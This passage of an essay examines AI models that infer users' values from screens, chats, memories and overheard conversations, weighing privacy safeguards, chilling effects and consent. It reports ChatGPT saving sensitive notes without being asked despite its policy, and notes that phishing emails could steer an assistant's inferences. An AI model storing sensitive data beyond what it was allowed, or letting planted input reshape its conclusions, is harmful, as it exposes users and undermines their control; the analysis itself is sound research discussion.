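Participants marked some statements as correct that they might not have wanted anyone to write down. One was that a participant was unhappy with their job. Another participant felt judged by a statement that they were struggling to fix bugs in their research project, while a third felt "validated" by one that they might be stressed by unread emails. Another wanted to hide any statements about their abilities, even true ones, and see only the suggestions. In the email study, someone said of an accurate statement that "it feels kind of weird seeing this in writing".

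Shaikh and colleagues think this candour may be partly because they asked the model for truthful assessments. They also point out that an assistant needs to know where someone is struggling to be able to help. Even if *Gumbo* hid the statements, it would still be using them.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed people what a language model could infer from their past chats and found a similar mix of reactions. Participants rated 77% of the inferences accurate, and several said they would use the tool to learn about themselves. One participant was uncomfortable with an inference about how they persevered under strain, which the model had drawn from chats about caregiving and coursework. The study's term for this is an "overstep concern", meaning that a system infers more than people consider necessary or useful.

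The privacy audit also missed some violations. Participants in the email study flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. One was surprised to see friends named. Another flagged three statements and explained that the model had inferred their interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence. An attacker could exploit this by sending emails designed to change what an assistant infers about someone.

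In the five-day study, the audit treated a sensitive topic as acceptable to store because the participant had discussed it with other people. That reasoning goes against contextual integrity, since telling a friend something doesn't mean agreeing to let a program keep it. The participant wanted stricter standards for the program than for their conversations with people, and a way to check the audit.

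Even an accurate list doesn't settle what the assistant should help with. Shaikh and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps a student cancel meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream. They disagreed about this case. The first author joked that his real self would enjoy procrastinating, while the advisers among them took the other side.

### From describing people to predicting them

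Statements about people are hard to check, so a follow-up project predicted their actions instead. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people's phone use for a month, totaling 1,800 hours and 1.9 million screenshots. They trained a model to predict what each person would do next, then compared its predictions with what happened.

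Another AI model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did. 17.1% of the predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means they got the main actions right but missed some details. Among the most confident predictions, the share rose to 26%. A person could do thousands of things next, so these results are better than they may sound, but the model was still mostly wrong about what people would do, even with a month of their screens to learn from.

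In the paper's example of a sequence to predict, someone has snoozed an alarm three times and is about to snooze it again. A correct prediction doesn't show whether the person wants to sleep in or wishes they could get up. The project also includes a simple assistant, SleepWalk, that carries out the predicted actions for the person. A perfectly accurate version could reopen a video app at midnight before the person did. The researchers note that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want help procrastinating.

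Coco, the desktop assistant that Shao and colleagues proposed, uses the GUM method to describe its user. In a week-long trial with ten people, its F1 score, which falls with both unwelcome suggestions and missed opportunities, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. This means that errors fell from about eight per welcome suggestion to nearly two. The true number may be higher, because the study counted a missed opportunity only when the person asked for help.

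The researchers couldn't see what Coco had learned about the participants because that information stayed on the participants' computers, so they examined one researcher's own copy. By the second day, it had learned to offer help when a "TODO" was visible on the screen. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were only scrolling through the document. These rules are useful for deciding when to interrupt, but they reveal little about what the researcher cares about.

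### What ChatGPT remembers

OpenAI's ChatGPT can save notes about a user, called memories, and draw on them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories. Of the 80 regular users who had requested copies of their chats under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them for the research, 65 had memories.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without an explicit request. The researchers looked for requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". This may have missed requests phrased differently, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in languages other than English. Even so, the share is so high that users probably didn't decide most of what ChatGPT kept.

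The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the notes. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them, and its labels agreed with human annotators' 74% of the time. The 28% figure is probably too low as a legal estimate, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and every note belongs to someone's account. It is better understood as the share of notes with recognisable personal details, such as names or facts about someone's finances.

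About 7% of the 2,050 notes, or roughly 144, contained data from the law's more sensitive categories, most often health. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked, but the keyword search found only 84 requests of any kind. If the labels and the search are roughly right, ChatGPT saved at least 60 sensitive notes without being asked.

The model also found psychological information in 52% of the notes, such as a fear of failure in major career decisions. Most of these notes recorded desires, including wishes, preferences and goals. ChatGPT therefore already keeps the kind of information an assistant would need to work out what someone values, without watching their screen or timing their pauses.

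GPT-4o classified 77% of ChatGPT's notes as stating or closely paraphrasing what users had typed, 14% as following logically from the conversation, and 9% as having little or no support. In one case, someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend.

Dash and colleagues then tested Attribution Shield, a tool meant to give ChatGPT less to remember by rewording questions so that they no longer refer to the user. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tested two versions on about 36 questions. GPT-4o rated the reworded question more private in 94% of cases for one version and 100% for the other. The researchers judged the answers just as useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively.

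This is promising, but the test is small and measures only which wording is more private. It doesn't establish that ChatGPT would save nothing about the reworded question, and OpenAI would still receive the question from the same account. Rewording may also work less well for questions about values. For example, good advice on balancing your career with your partner's depends on personal details.

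### A watch that listens

Apple's Siri Recap takes notes on conversations around the person wearing an Apple Watch. *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Siri Recap became available in a test version on 3 November 2026 and gives people nearby no signal that it is on. The wearer has to turn it on and can restrict it to certain times or places.

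Apple describes a process designed to keep the audio from everyone, including Apple. The watch holds the audio in a sealed part of its chip, encrypts it and sends it to the same kind of sealed part in the wearer's iPhone. The phone transcribes the speech there, condenses the transcript to less than half its length and sends the condensed text to Apple's servers, where a larger model writes a short summary and returns it. Apple says that it keeps no audio, that its servers don't store the text, and that outside experts can verify this. The wearer can set unsaved summaries to disappear after up to seven days.

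Condensing the transcript removes filler words and signs of tone, which are much of the evidence of hesitation in speech. It keeps the topics, which may be just as private.

The journalist Joseph Cox wore the watch over a long weekend with Siri Recap on, as he describes in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026). It summarised his chat with a barista, who didn't know it was listening. It also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, which Cox hadn't been paying attention to, including their holiday plans and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. At home, it summarised his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room.

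Apple says the feature prioritizes conversations the wearer is taking part in, using signals such as how long and how clearly people speak. It also says the summaries don't attribute remarks to specific speakers, although they may include names that someone mentions. The software is designed to leave out financial data and some other sensitive information, but Apple warns that this filtering can fail and asks wearers to consider the people around them.

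Cox's test was one person's experience with unfinished software, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. But it does show that removing the audio didn't protect the people in the café or his partner, because the summary itself contained private details. According to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026), the partner said the watch's account of the therapy session was also inaccurate.

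Similar products are already in use. TechRadar's *What is Siri Recaps?* compares the watch to Bee, an always-listening device from Amazon. Cox mentions people who use the note-taking app Granola at work, in bars and on dates, and a man who uploaded transcripts of his dates to Claude. These records also include people other than the person who benefits from them.

### Keeping the data on the device

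Processing data on a person's own device is the most obvious safeguard, but some of the research hasn't fully done this. The GUM paper says that all data stays on the user's device. In its studies, the statements were stored on participants' computers, but the models that read the emails and screenshots ran on servers the research team controlled. The models had about 70 billion parameters, too many for most home computers. Using these servers for this step was better than sending the data to an outside AI company, but participants still had to trust the researchers with everything on their screens.

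In the follow-up study on phones, the team labeled the screenshots with a Google cloud service that their university had approved for health data. Coco kept more data local. The part that watches the screen used a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, and ran entirely on a single high-end graphics card. Only counts of accepted suggestions, rejected suggestions and requests for help left the participants' computers.

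This protection can end when the assistant uses the information it has gathered. Coco passes its notes to a separate agent that carries out tasks and can search Coco's long-term memory. If that agent runs on a company's servers, some of Coco's conclusions go there even though the screenshots don't. Gumbo could similarly send requests to Google's Gemini if the user turned on web search.

Local storage also doesn't protect against people who can reach the device. A partner who knows the passcode could read that someone is unhappy with their job, without searching months of emails for signs of it. A burglar or hacker could learn a great deal from one page of statements about the user, without going through a million screenshots.

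### Deleting the recordings sooner

Keeping recordings only briefly reduces what a thief, a company or a court can later obtain, but it also limits what an assistant can learn, since a habit may become visible only over months. Developers can try to avoid this tradeoff by deleting the recordings and keeping the conclusions. One version in the next-action project discards each recorded action after learning from it but never clears its memory of past reasoning about the user.

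This removes much sensitive material, such as other people's messages, but it can also remove the evidence someone would need to challenge a conclusion. If an assistant records that a person lacks self-control at night and then deletes the crash log, nobody can discover that the phone had frozen. Keeping a short explanation with each statement, as the GUM does, would help only if the explanation included the right facts.

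### Learning from many people at once

*Federated learning* lets a company train a shared model without collecting people's data in one place. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The company averages the changes from many phones and sends out the improved model. A company could use this method to learn which late-night suggestions people tend to dismiss, while each person's viewing history stays on their phone.

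In federated learning, the changes a phone sends to the shared model can still reveal information about the data behind them, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of that data. Cryptography can hide each phone's changes from the company training the model, but the finished model may still have memorised unusual details. Federated learning also doesn't stop the phone from using the shared model to draw conclusions about its owner.

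*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect what others see, usually by adding randomness. Suppose a company wants to know how many people overrode their sleep limit last night. Each phone secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports the truth. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

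Someone who overrode the limit therefore has a 75% chance of reporting "yes", and someone who didn't has a 25% chance. If 300 people out of 1,000 overrode it, the company can expect 225 + 175 = 400 reports of "yes". It can work backwards from this:

(400/1,000 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.30

The estimate will typically be off by about three percentage points. Yet the company can't be sure whether any particular person overrode the limit, because only 56% of the people who reported "yes" really did. A report is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other. The natural logarithm of this factor, about 1.1, is the *privacy loss*, usually written ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but a less accurate estimate.

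The protection weakens if the company asks every night and the phone flips new coins each time. After 30 nights, a person who always overrode the limit would have reported "yes" about 22 or 23 times, and a person who never did about 7 or 8 times, so the company could easily tell them apart. A system that studies habits must therefore limit total privacy loss over time, not just for each question.

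Companies can also study conversations in aggregate. A language model might summarise each chat, remove identifying details and group similar summaries, so that employees see only groups above a certain size. Employees could learn that many people ask for help with late-night viewing without reading anyone's chat. But the model still processes every conversation, and the company may keep the originals. A detail the model misses could also identify someone, especially in a small group.

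Like the anonymous timing data, these methods suit questions about populations rather than individuals. Noise strong enough to hide a person's habits from the assistant also prevents the assistant from learning them.

### Letting people edit their profiles

A profile that people can read and edit is the most direct safeguard against mistaken conclusions. Gumbo, ChatGPT and Siri Recap all let users change or delete stored information. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help unasked, recommends making personalisation "correctable and legible, not only accurate". It suggests that an assistant should learn gradually and be easy to correct.

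But people have to read the profile before they can correct it, and few social media users touch even simple controls. Someone who finds the statements judgmental has an extra reason not to look. Deleting a statement may only help temporarily, because the program can infer it again from the same behaviour unless it remembers the correction. The barista also can't edit a summary on a customer's watch.

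People also can't easily limit what software can infer about them by choosing which data to share. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) points out that an app with access to someone's calendar can infer their health status. Earlier research on app permissions focused mostly on whether people understood what data they were sharing, not on what an app could infer from it.

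### Four questions for each system

The table below applies the questions about who holds a record, for how long, for what purpose, and what control the person has.

| System | Who holds the record | How long | Purpose | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUM and Gumbo, as tested | The user holds the statements, but the research team's servers process the emails and screenshots | Old statements count for less, but even discredited ones stay on the list | To suggest and carry out tasks, and to inform any other app the user allows | Read, edit and delete statements, and choose which sources the program observes |
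| Coco, as tested | The user | Long-term memory, with only selected details from the recordings | To learn when to offer help, and to give a second agent background for its tasks | Turn observation off. Shao and colleagues also recommend controls to inspect, correct and reset what it learns |
| ChatGPT's memory | OpenAI | It carries over from one conversation to the next | To personalise later answers | Review, change and delete notes, though ChatGPT usually decides what to save |
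| Siri Recap | The wearer holds the summaries, and Apple says it can't read them | Up to seven days if the wearer chooses automatic deletion, or longer if they save a summary | To help the wearer remember conversations | The wearer can edit, delete and pause. Other people have no controls |

Apple also lets users export a log of the requests their devices have sent to its servers, which helps them check where their data goes. Such a log is less helpful for judging what the data is used for. For example, a GUM may collect statements to schedule reminders and later, with the user's permission, provide them to a shopping app. The user may not realise how much the app could infer from them.

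In a CNN review quoted in EPIC's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks*, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, said it may be impossible to build an assistant that knows more about its user while preserving privacy. Coco learned from its users without sending their screens anywhere, which suggests that she is too pessimistic about privacy from companies. Her doubt seems better founded about the privacy of other people in the room, and of users who would rather nobody drew conclusions about them at all.

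### Is a private inference still surveillance?

Suppose an assistant runs entirely on someone's phone, sends nothing out, and concludes that they regret watching videos after midnight. One view is that this isn't surveillance, because nobody else is watching. The person has chosen to record their own behaviour, as they might with a diary or a step counter. If they set the purpose and can read and delete everything, the assistant gives no one else any power over them. Calling this surveillance would group it with an employer secretly logging keystrokes, and would hide the most important difference between the two.

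The other answer is that the assistant still fits Lyon's definition of surveillance, which doesn't require anyone else to see the data. Unlike a diary, the assistant records things the person never chose to write down and draws conclusions they may not expect. The developer also decides what the assistant looks for and when it steps in. An update could change either without any data leaving the phone, for example by having the assistant promote the developer's own video service to people awake at midnight.

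The first answer is convincing when the user controls the assistant's purpose, but where the data is stored can't guarantee that control. A person who asks an assistant to help them sleep, and can check and change how it does so, is using a tool on themselves. If the developer can redirect the assistant towards the developer's own goals, the person is under surveillance even if the developer never sees the record.

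Neither answer covers Cox's partner. Lyon's definition may not apply, because the summary of the therapy session was on Cox's own devices and he wasn't trying to influence or manage anyone with it. But the partner still lost control of a private conversation to someone else's device.

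## What studies show about people who know they are watched

The barista and the partner in Cox's test didn't know a watch was listening, so they had no reason to change what they said. Someone who installs an assistant that reads their behaviour knows they are being observed, and may avoid things they don't want on record or do things they otherwise wouldn't in order to teach the assistant something. The assistant would then be learning from behaviour that its own presence had changed.

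### Two ways to change the record

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful acts or speech because someone may be observing them. *Strategic behaviour* towards an algorithm means acting partly to influence what it learns. Skipping a video about a disease because an insurer might find out is an example of a chilling effect, while skipping it to avoid a week of similar videos is strategic behaviour.

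Suppose someone sees ten celebrity gossip videos and ten documentaries, and enjoys eight of the gossip videos and four of the documentaries. Here are four ways they might use the "like" button.

| What the person does | Gossip videos liked | Documentaries liked | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes every video they enjoy | 8 | 4 | They prefer gossip, two to one |
| Worries about being recorded and likes half as much of everything | 4 | 2 | They prefer gossip, two to one, but with half the evidence |
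| Feels embarrassed about the gossip and hides most of it | 2 | 4 | They prefer documentaries, two to one |
| Wants to see less gossip in future and withholds likes from most of it | 2 | 4 | They prefer documentaries, two to one |

The embarrassed person and the one who wants less gossip leave identical records, but they need different help. The embarrassed person would like more gossip if nobody else could find out. The other person enjoys gossip but doesn't want a feed full of it, so their strategic likes may reflect their values better than honest ones would. Russell's assistance game allows for this because the person may try to teach the robot, though the robot has to recognise the behaviour as teaching.

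### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring the internet on a very large scale. The news gave researchers a natural experiment, because it suddenly changed what people believed about who might be watching them.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined monthly page views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terms listed under terrorism in the US Department of Homeland Security's guide to monitoring social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average views fell by 19%, from about 2.78 million a month before the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance to 2.25 million after.

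Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, because an average can't distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline. The gap between the lines in June 2013 was more than 30% of the previous month's views. But views of the article on Hamas had spiked during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With that article excluded, the gap was 24%, and the trend changed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month before the disclosures to a loss of about 26,000 a month afterward.

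Traffic to the Hamas article also suggests that strong curiosity can outweigh caution. The article usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 1.2 million in July 2014, during the Gaza conflict and a year after the disclosures. Penney notes that the conflict may instead have attracted new readers who were less worried about surveillance.

To find out whether readers were avoiding terrorism in particular, Penney compared the articles that people rated most sensitive with several other groups.

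| Wikipedia articles | Estimated immediate drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles related to terrorism | 26% |
| 23 articles related to domestic security | 19% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |
| 26 of the most popular articles | 7% |
| 34 articles related to infrastructure | 2% |

The domestic security articles are a problem for the chilling explanation. Penney expected their views to hold steady, since few people would worry about reading an article on the coast guard, yet they fell by nearly as large a share as views of the terrorism articles. Penney calls this drop statistically insignificant, but its reported p-value is 0.010, which would normally count as significant. Correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months shrinks the drop to 7%, which is no longer significant, and leaves the drop for terrorism at 25%. The case that readers avoided terrorism articles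 in particular therefore depends heavily on that correction.

The later decline may partly reflect a move to phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review that praises the study's careful method, points out that the data covered only desktop views, which mobile views were gradually replacing. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole included mobile views, so they could keep rising while desktop reading fell. But a gradual move to phones wouldn't explain a sudden drop in one month.

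The news may also have changed what people were curious about. An article on the blog Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that months of stories about the NSA may have distracted readers from terrorism. Penney also could not tell whether people who stopped reading the Wikipedia articles found the same information elsewhere. These results are good evidence that reading habits changed, but weaker evidence that fear caused the change. The effect of fear was probably smaller than the 30% estimate.

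In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker looked for a similar change by comparing Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013. According to Penney, they found a 5% fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, calls the change in the United States "small but definite" and the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

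People in different countries also seem to have avoided different searches. According to Priceonomics, Americans didn't cut back on personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", but people elsewhere did. Distraction is a less convincing explanation for the drop in these searches, since stories about the NSA would have no obvious effect on people's interest in escorts. But the analysis only compared searches before and after the news, so other events could have contributed.

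An assistant would lose more from people's silence about their opinions than from a few missing searches, because opinions are more direct evidence of what someone cares about. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a later chapter, Marthews and Tucker report that research since the disclosures has also found a chilling effect on the expression of controversial opinions. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* credits Stoycheff's 2016 study of minority views, among other work, with new insights, but describes significant gaps in the evidence on chilling effects overall.

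### Listeners who train their recommender

Experiments make it easier to establish a cause, because researchers can change what people believe and keep everything else the same. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. The player chose songs at random, regardless of what people pressed.

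The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the others that the study was about what people in general like. After a five-minute warm-up, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another group that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song.

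In the next five minutes, people in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second. An observer who took these responses at face value would think the first group had much stronger opinions about music. Those who heard about listening time gave an average of 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people who received no hint. Nobody had told them to use the buttons less, so the participants weren't simply following instructions.

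Listening time is closer to the pauses an assistant might interpret. People who were told the algorithm tracked it didn't listen longer on average, but their times seemed to vary more between songs. That would make sense if they stayed longer with songs they wanted more of and left the others sooner. The evidence for this extra variation was weak, and the result wasn't significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

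Expecting recommendations had a clearer effect. People who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs in the first five seconds, and spent roughly a fifth less time on a typical song. They were apparently hurrying through the music to give the algorithm more feedback. An observer who took listening time as a measure of enjoyment would wrongly conclude that they liked the songs less.

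Younger and older people both behaved strategically, but in somewhat different ways. Expecting recommendations led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips and older people to make 1.3 more. An assistant would therefore need to account for how a user tries to train it, as well as whether they do.

Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use in daily life or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, and 28% did not. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and its results varied widely over ten attempts. The question also gave examples of this behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

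Some respondents said they held back because of commercial profiling. They avoided clicking on advertisements, searched for embarrassing things only in private browsing mode, or didn't press "like" on songs they enjoyed. One participant said they click away quickly from anything uninteresting because "I do not want to linger too long". This person's short pauses are partly meant to influence the algorithm, so interpreting them with the drift-diffusion model would give the wrong result.

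Other participants gave positive signals about things they disliked. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like, hoping to help the algorithm recommend more punk. Another leaves videos they dislike playing in an empty room so that YouTube can't predict their tastes too closely.

This could also mislead a company testing a new algorithm. If likes go up, users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may dislike them and be pressing like more often to get different ones. Cen and colleagues point out this possibility, but their experiment can't show how common it is on real platforms.

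### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

People may also change how they describe themselves when they think an AI is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) tested this in 12 studies, mostly of job or college applications, with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive for an AI assessor than for a human one.

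One of the studies also had a group with no assessor, which gives some idea of how people describe themselves when nothing depends on it. The 1,138 participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI, so ratings rose more than twice as much with an AI as with a human.

Goergen and colleagues calculated who would get a job if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6. They found that 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. But people's answers also vary from day to day, so the AI probably didn't cause all of these differences.

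The effect also appeared in a study of real applications. In it, 1,789 people applied to join a pool of research participants by ranking eight qualities according to how well each described them. They ranked the analytical qualities higher when they thought an algorithm would assess them, though the difference was small.

The shift seems to depend on what people believe an AI looks for. It disappeared when the researchers asked applicants why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and it reversed when they asked people to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the shift but didn't remove it.

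In an exploratory result, participants who expected an AI to assess them also emphasized ethical and social considerations less when describing how they approach tasks. This is more worrying for a system that tries to learn people's values. Someone who thinks of their assistant as a calculating machine might similarly tell it about deadlines and costs but leave out a promise to a friend.

### Why people confide in chatbots

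Yet many people tell chatbots things they hide from those close to them. Cotton imagines a student who is too embarrassed to ask a doctor whether their drinking is a problem, and asks a chatbot instead. According to Cotton, researchers have found for years that people reveal sensitive information, such as drug use and suicidal thoughts, more willingly to computers than to people. Talking to a machine makes them feel more anonymous and less exposed to judgement.

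Cotton compares a chatbot to a maid who notices lipstick on her employer's collar. The employer doesn't hide it because he doesn't regard her as an equal whose opinion matters. People may likewise not try to impress a chatbot. Cotton adds that when a system is good at conversation, people easily forget they are also disclosing things to a company.

This seems to conflict with the studies of AI assessors, but the stakes were different. An applicant knows that the AI's judgement could lead to rejection, while the student may expect only an answer. People may be candid with a machine until they think it is evaluating them. If so, a chatbot that remembers could make people more guarded, especially after it mentions an old confession in an unrelated conversation. It could also make them more open if they found its memory useful.

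Even a large number of confessions wouldn't show how much people withhold. Someone who tells a chatbot about their drinking may say nothing about their debts. Facebook could count posts that people typed and didn't send, but when someone drops a question before typing anything, there is no record to count.

### Would people hold back from their own assistant?

Governments and employers can punish or reject people because of what they learn about them. An assistant that works for its user has no such power of its own, so the chilling effect should be weaker, at least if nobody else can read the record. But according to Tucker's chapter, watching one individual conveys more interest in that person than mass surveillance does, and a driver who panics at the sight of a police car may barely react to news about the NSA. This is a reason for caution with a personal assistant, which pays attention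 to one person all day.

Avoidance could reverse an assistant's conclusions. In the earlier example, someone opened a video app on 25 nights out of 30, and the noisy rationality formula gave video a value 1.6 units higher than sleep. Suppose that on 15 of those nights they watch on a laptop instead, because the phone keeps a log. The phone then records 10 nights of video and 20 of sleep, and the same formula gives sleep a value 0.7 units higher than video. If the person does want to sleep more, this conclusion is helpful by accident, but the assistant will badly underestimate how often they watch video instead of sleeping.

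Strategic behaviour probably carries over to assistants more easily than fear does. In the music experiment, people changed their behaviour when they expected to benefit from what the algorithm learned, so a more helpful assistant might give its user more reason to act strategically. For example, the person at midnight might close the app quickly to stop the assistant from suggesting more late-night videos. Closing it quickly would be useful evidence of what they want from the assistant, but poor evidence of how strongly the videos tempted them.

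An assistant could make such signals less necessary by letting people say, "I enjoyed this, but don't suggest more of it," although many might not bother. Secretly recording people would also prevent them from adapting to the assistant, but it would take away their chance to object.

### A direct test

A direct test could, like the music experiment, give everyone the same suggestions whatever they do. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to an assistant that keeps no record of their behaviour, one that keeps a record only they can read, or one that shares its record with a company. What volunteers are told about the records would have to be true, and they would all have to agree in advance to any of the three arrangements. The test should last several months, because people may become less cautious as they get used to the assistant, or more cautious once they see what it has inferred.

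At the end of the study, the researchers could ask everyone once whether they had avoided a topic or switched to another device because of the assistant. Comparing the assistants' logs wouldn't be enough, since one group would have none and the other groups' logs might be incomplete. To encourage honest answers, each phone could randomise its owner's reply with the coin flips described earlier. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about nine percentage points, so detecting a small effect would require many more people.

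The researchers could also ask people in the two recorded groups, at a calm moment, which of the assistant's conclusions they agreed with. If people held back less when only they could read the record, keeping it private would improve the assistant's evidence as well as protect its user. If they held back just as much, the problem would be that the assistant was observing them at all, and storing the data on the phone wouldn't solve it.

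## What law and surveys say about consent to inference

Volunteers in such a test would know what they were agreeing to, because the researchers would have to tell them truthfully who could read the record. People who install a commercial assistant usually know much less. They can agree to let it record when they open a video app, but they can't foresee what it will infer from a year of those records, and often the developer can't either.

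Pauses make this harder because someone who waits forty seconds probably isn't trying to tell anyone anything, unlike someone who chooses to type "I want to be asleep by midnight."

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) imagines a shopper who gets a 10% discount for letting an online shop track what she looks at. She isn't planning to buy anything embarrassing, so the offer looks harmless. To judge the risk properly, she would have to know how the shop's algorithm works and what other data it uses, including data about other customers. Suppose many people who close and reopen an app at midnight have gambling debts. A company that knew this could infer that a user who does the same may have them too, based on records that user has never seen. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, says he still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

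### What people think they have agreed to

Many people misunderstand privacy policies. Solove cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects about users confidential. In an experiment by Kirsten Martin, people who read a privacy notice still thought it protected their data more than it did.

Clearer privacy notices may not solve the problem. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people notices of varying simplicity and found that simplicity had essentially no effect on what they understood or were willing to disclose. Notices have also grown longer, from an average of 2,514 words in 2008 to an average of 3,964 for the twenty most-used apps in 2018.

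These studies are fairly old, and they asked about collecting and sharing data, not about inference. But people who misjudge where their data goes are probably no better at predicting what a company will infer from it.

### Four ways of asking

| Method | How it would work for the midnight record | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at sign-up | The person accepts the terms once, and these cover every later night | The person installs the assistant for one clear purpose, such as sleeping earlier | Nobody knows yet what the assistant will conclude |
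| Opt-out | The assistant interprets pauses unless the person turns this off | The stakes are low and the switch is easy to find | The person may never have seen the setting |
| Explicit consent for sensitive inferences | The assistant asks before drawing conclusions about, for example, the person's health | The developer can name the conclusion in advance, as with an app that predicts pregnancy | The most embarrassing conclusion may not be on the list of sensitive ones |
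| Just-in-time consent | The assistant asks when it is about to draw or use a conclusion | Questions are rare and concern something that has just happened | People who get many questions stop reading them |

In the United States, a company can often post a notice and treat anyone who keeps using its service as having agreed. When a company relies on consent under the EU's GDPR, people must actively agree, for example by ticking a box. European regulators say the company must first tell them who controls the data, what type of data it is, what it is for, that they can withdraw consent, and whether any automated decisions are involved. A company could disclose all of this, describing the data as "app activity, used to personalise your experience", without mentioning that it may conclude someone has poor self-control.

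Opt-out settings depend on people noticing and bothering to change them, and Meta's figures on hidden like counts suggest that few do. Solove would still allow opt-out for low-risk uses, since many people don't want to answer questions about everything. Remembering where a video stopped is probably low-risk, but estimating when a person is least able to resist another video is not.

Explicit consent demands more of a company, but Solove thinks it can also embolden one. A firm with a record of everyone clicking "accept" may feel entitled to do more with the data than a firm that relies on people's silence. Asking for consent can also reveal what an assistant suspects. If it asks, "May I work out whether you have insomnia?", the person learns of the suspicion, and a partner may see the question on the screen. The assistant could ask about health in general before it suspects anything, but then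 the person is again agreeing to something vague.

US law once required something close to just-in-time consent for videos. A company needed a customer's consent to disclose each video they had watched. Netflix wanted to make it easier for people to share their viewing on social media, and Congress changed the law to allow a single consent that lasts up to two years. Solove cites the legal scholar William McGeveran's objection that people who decide about each video are more likely to notice the one they want to keep private. But an assistant that asked about ten conclusions a day, at twenty seconds each, would take about twenty hours of a person's time a year.

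A person who is asked for consent at midnight, when they want to watch a video, will probably press whichever button dismisses the question. Asking the next afternoon would avoid this, but by then the assistant would have recorded the behaviour and perhaps interpreted it.

### Contextual integrity

Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, not only on consent. The theory describes a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. When a patient tells a doctor about insomnia, the doctor may tell a specialist. If the doctor told the patient's employer, the information would be the same, but the recipient and the terms would be wrong.

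Most people expect a video app to remember where they stopped a film, but not to tell a life insurer that they were watching at midnight, even if the terms of service allow it. The theory of contextual integrity explains why people can feel betrayed by something they technically agreed to. It also applies to people who never had a chance to agree.

Inference is harder for the theory to handle, because the conclusion may be a new kind of information that nobody sent. The company took a series of times the person supplied and produced a statement about their character. We can treat that statement as a separate flow and ask whether a video company should have it. But personal assistants are new, so there may be no settled norm to apply. People might compare an assistant to a diary, a friend, a doctor or a salesperson, and each comparison suggests different rules.

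Norms can also change because companies keep pushing against them. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) points out that a practice can become normal without being justified. A partial answer, from Nissenbaum's theory, is to ask whether a new practice serves the purposes of its setting. To apply this test to an assistant, people would first have to agree on what those purposes are.

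### Limits that apply whatever the person agrees to

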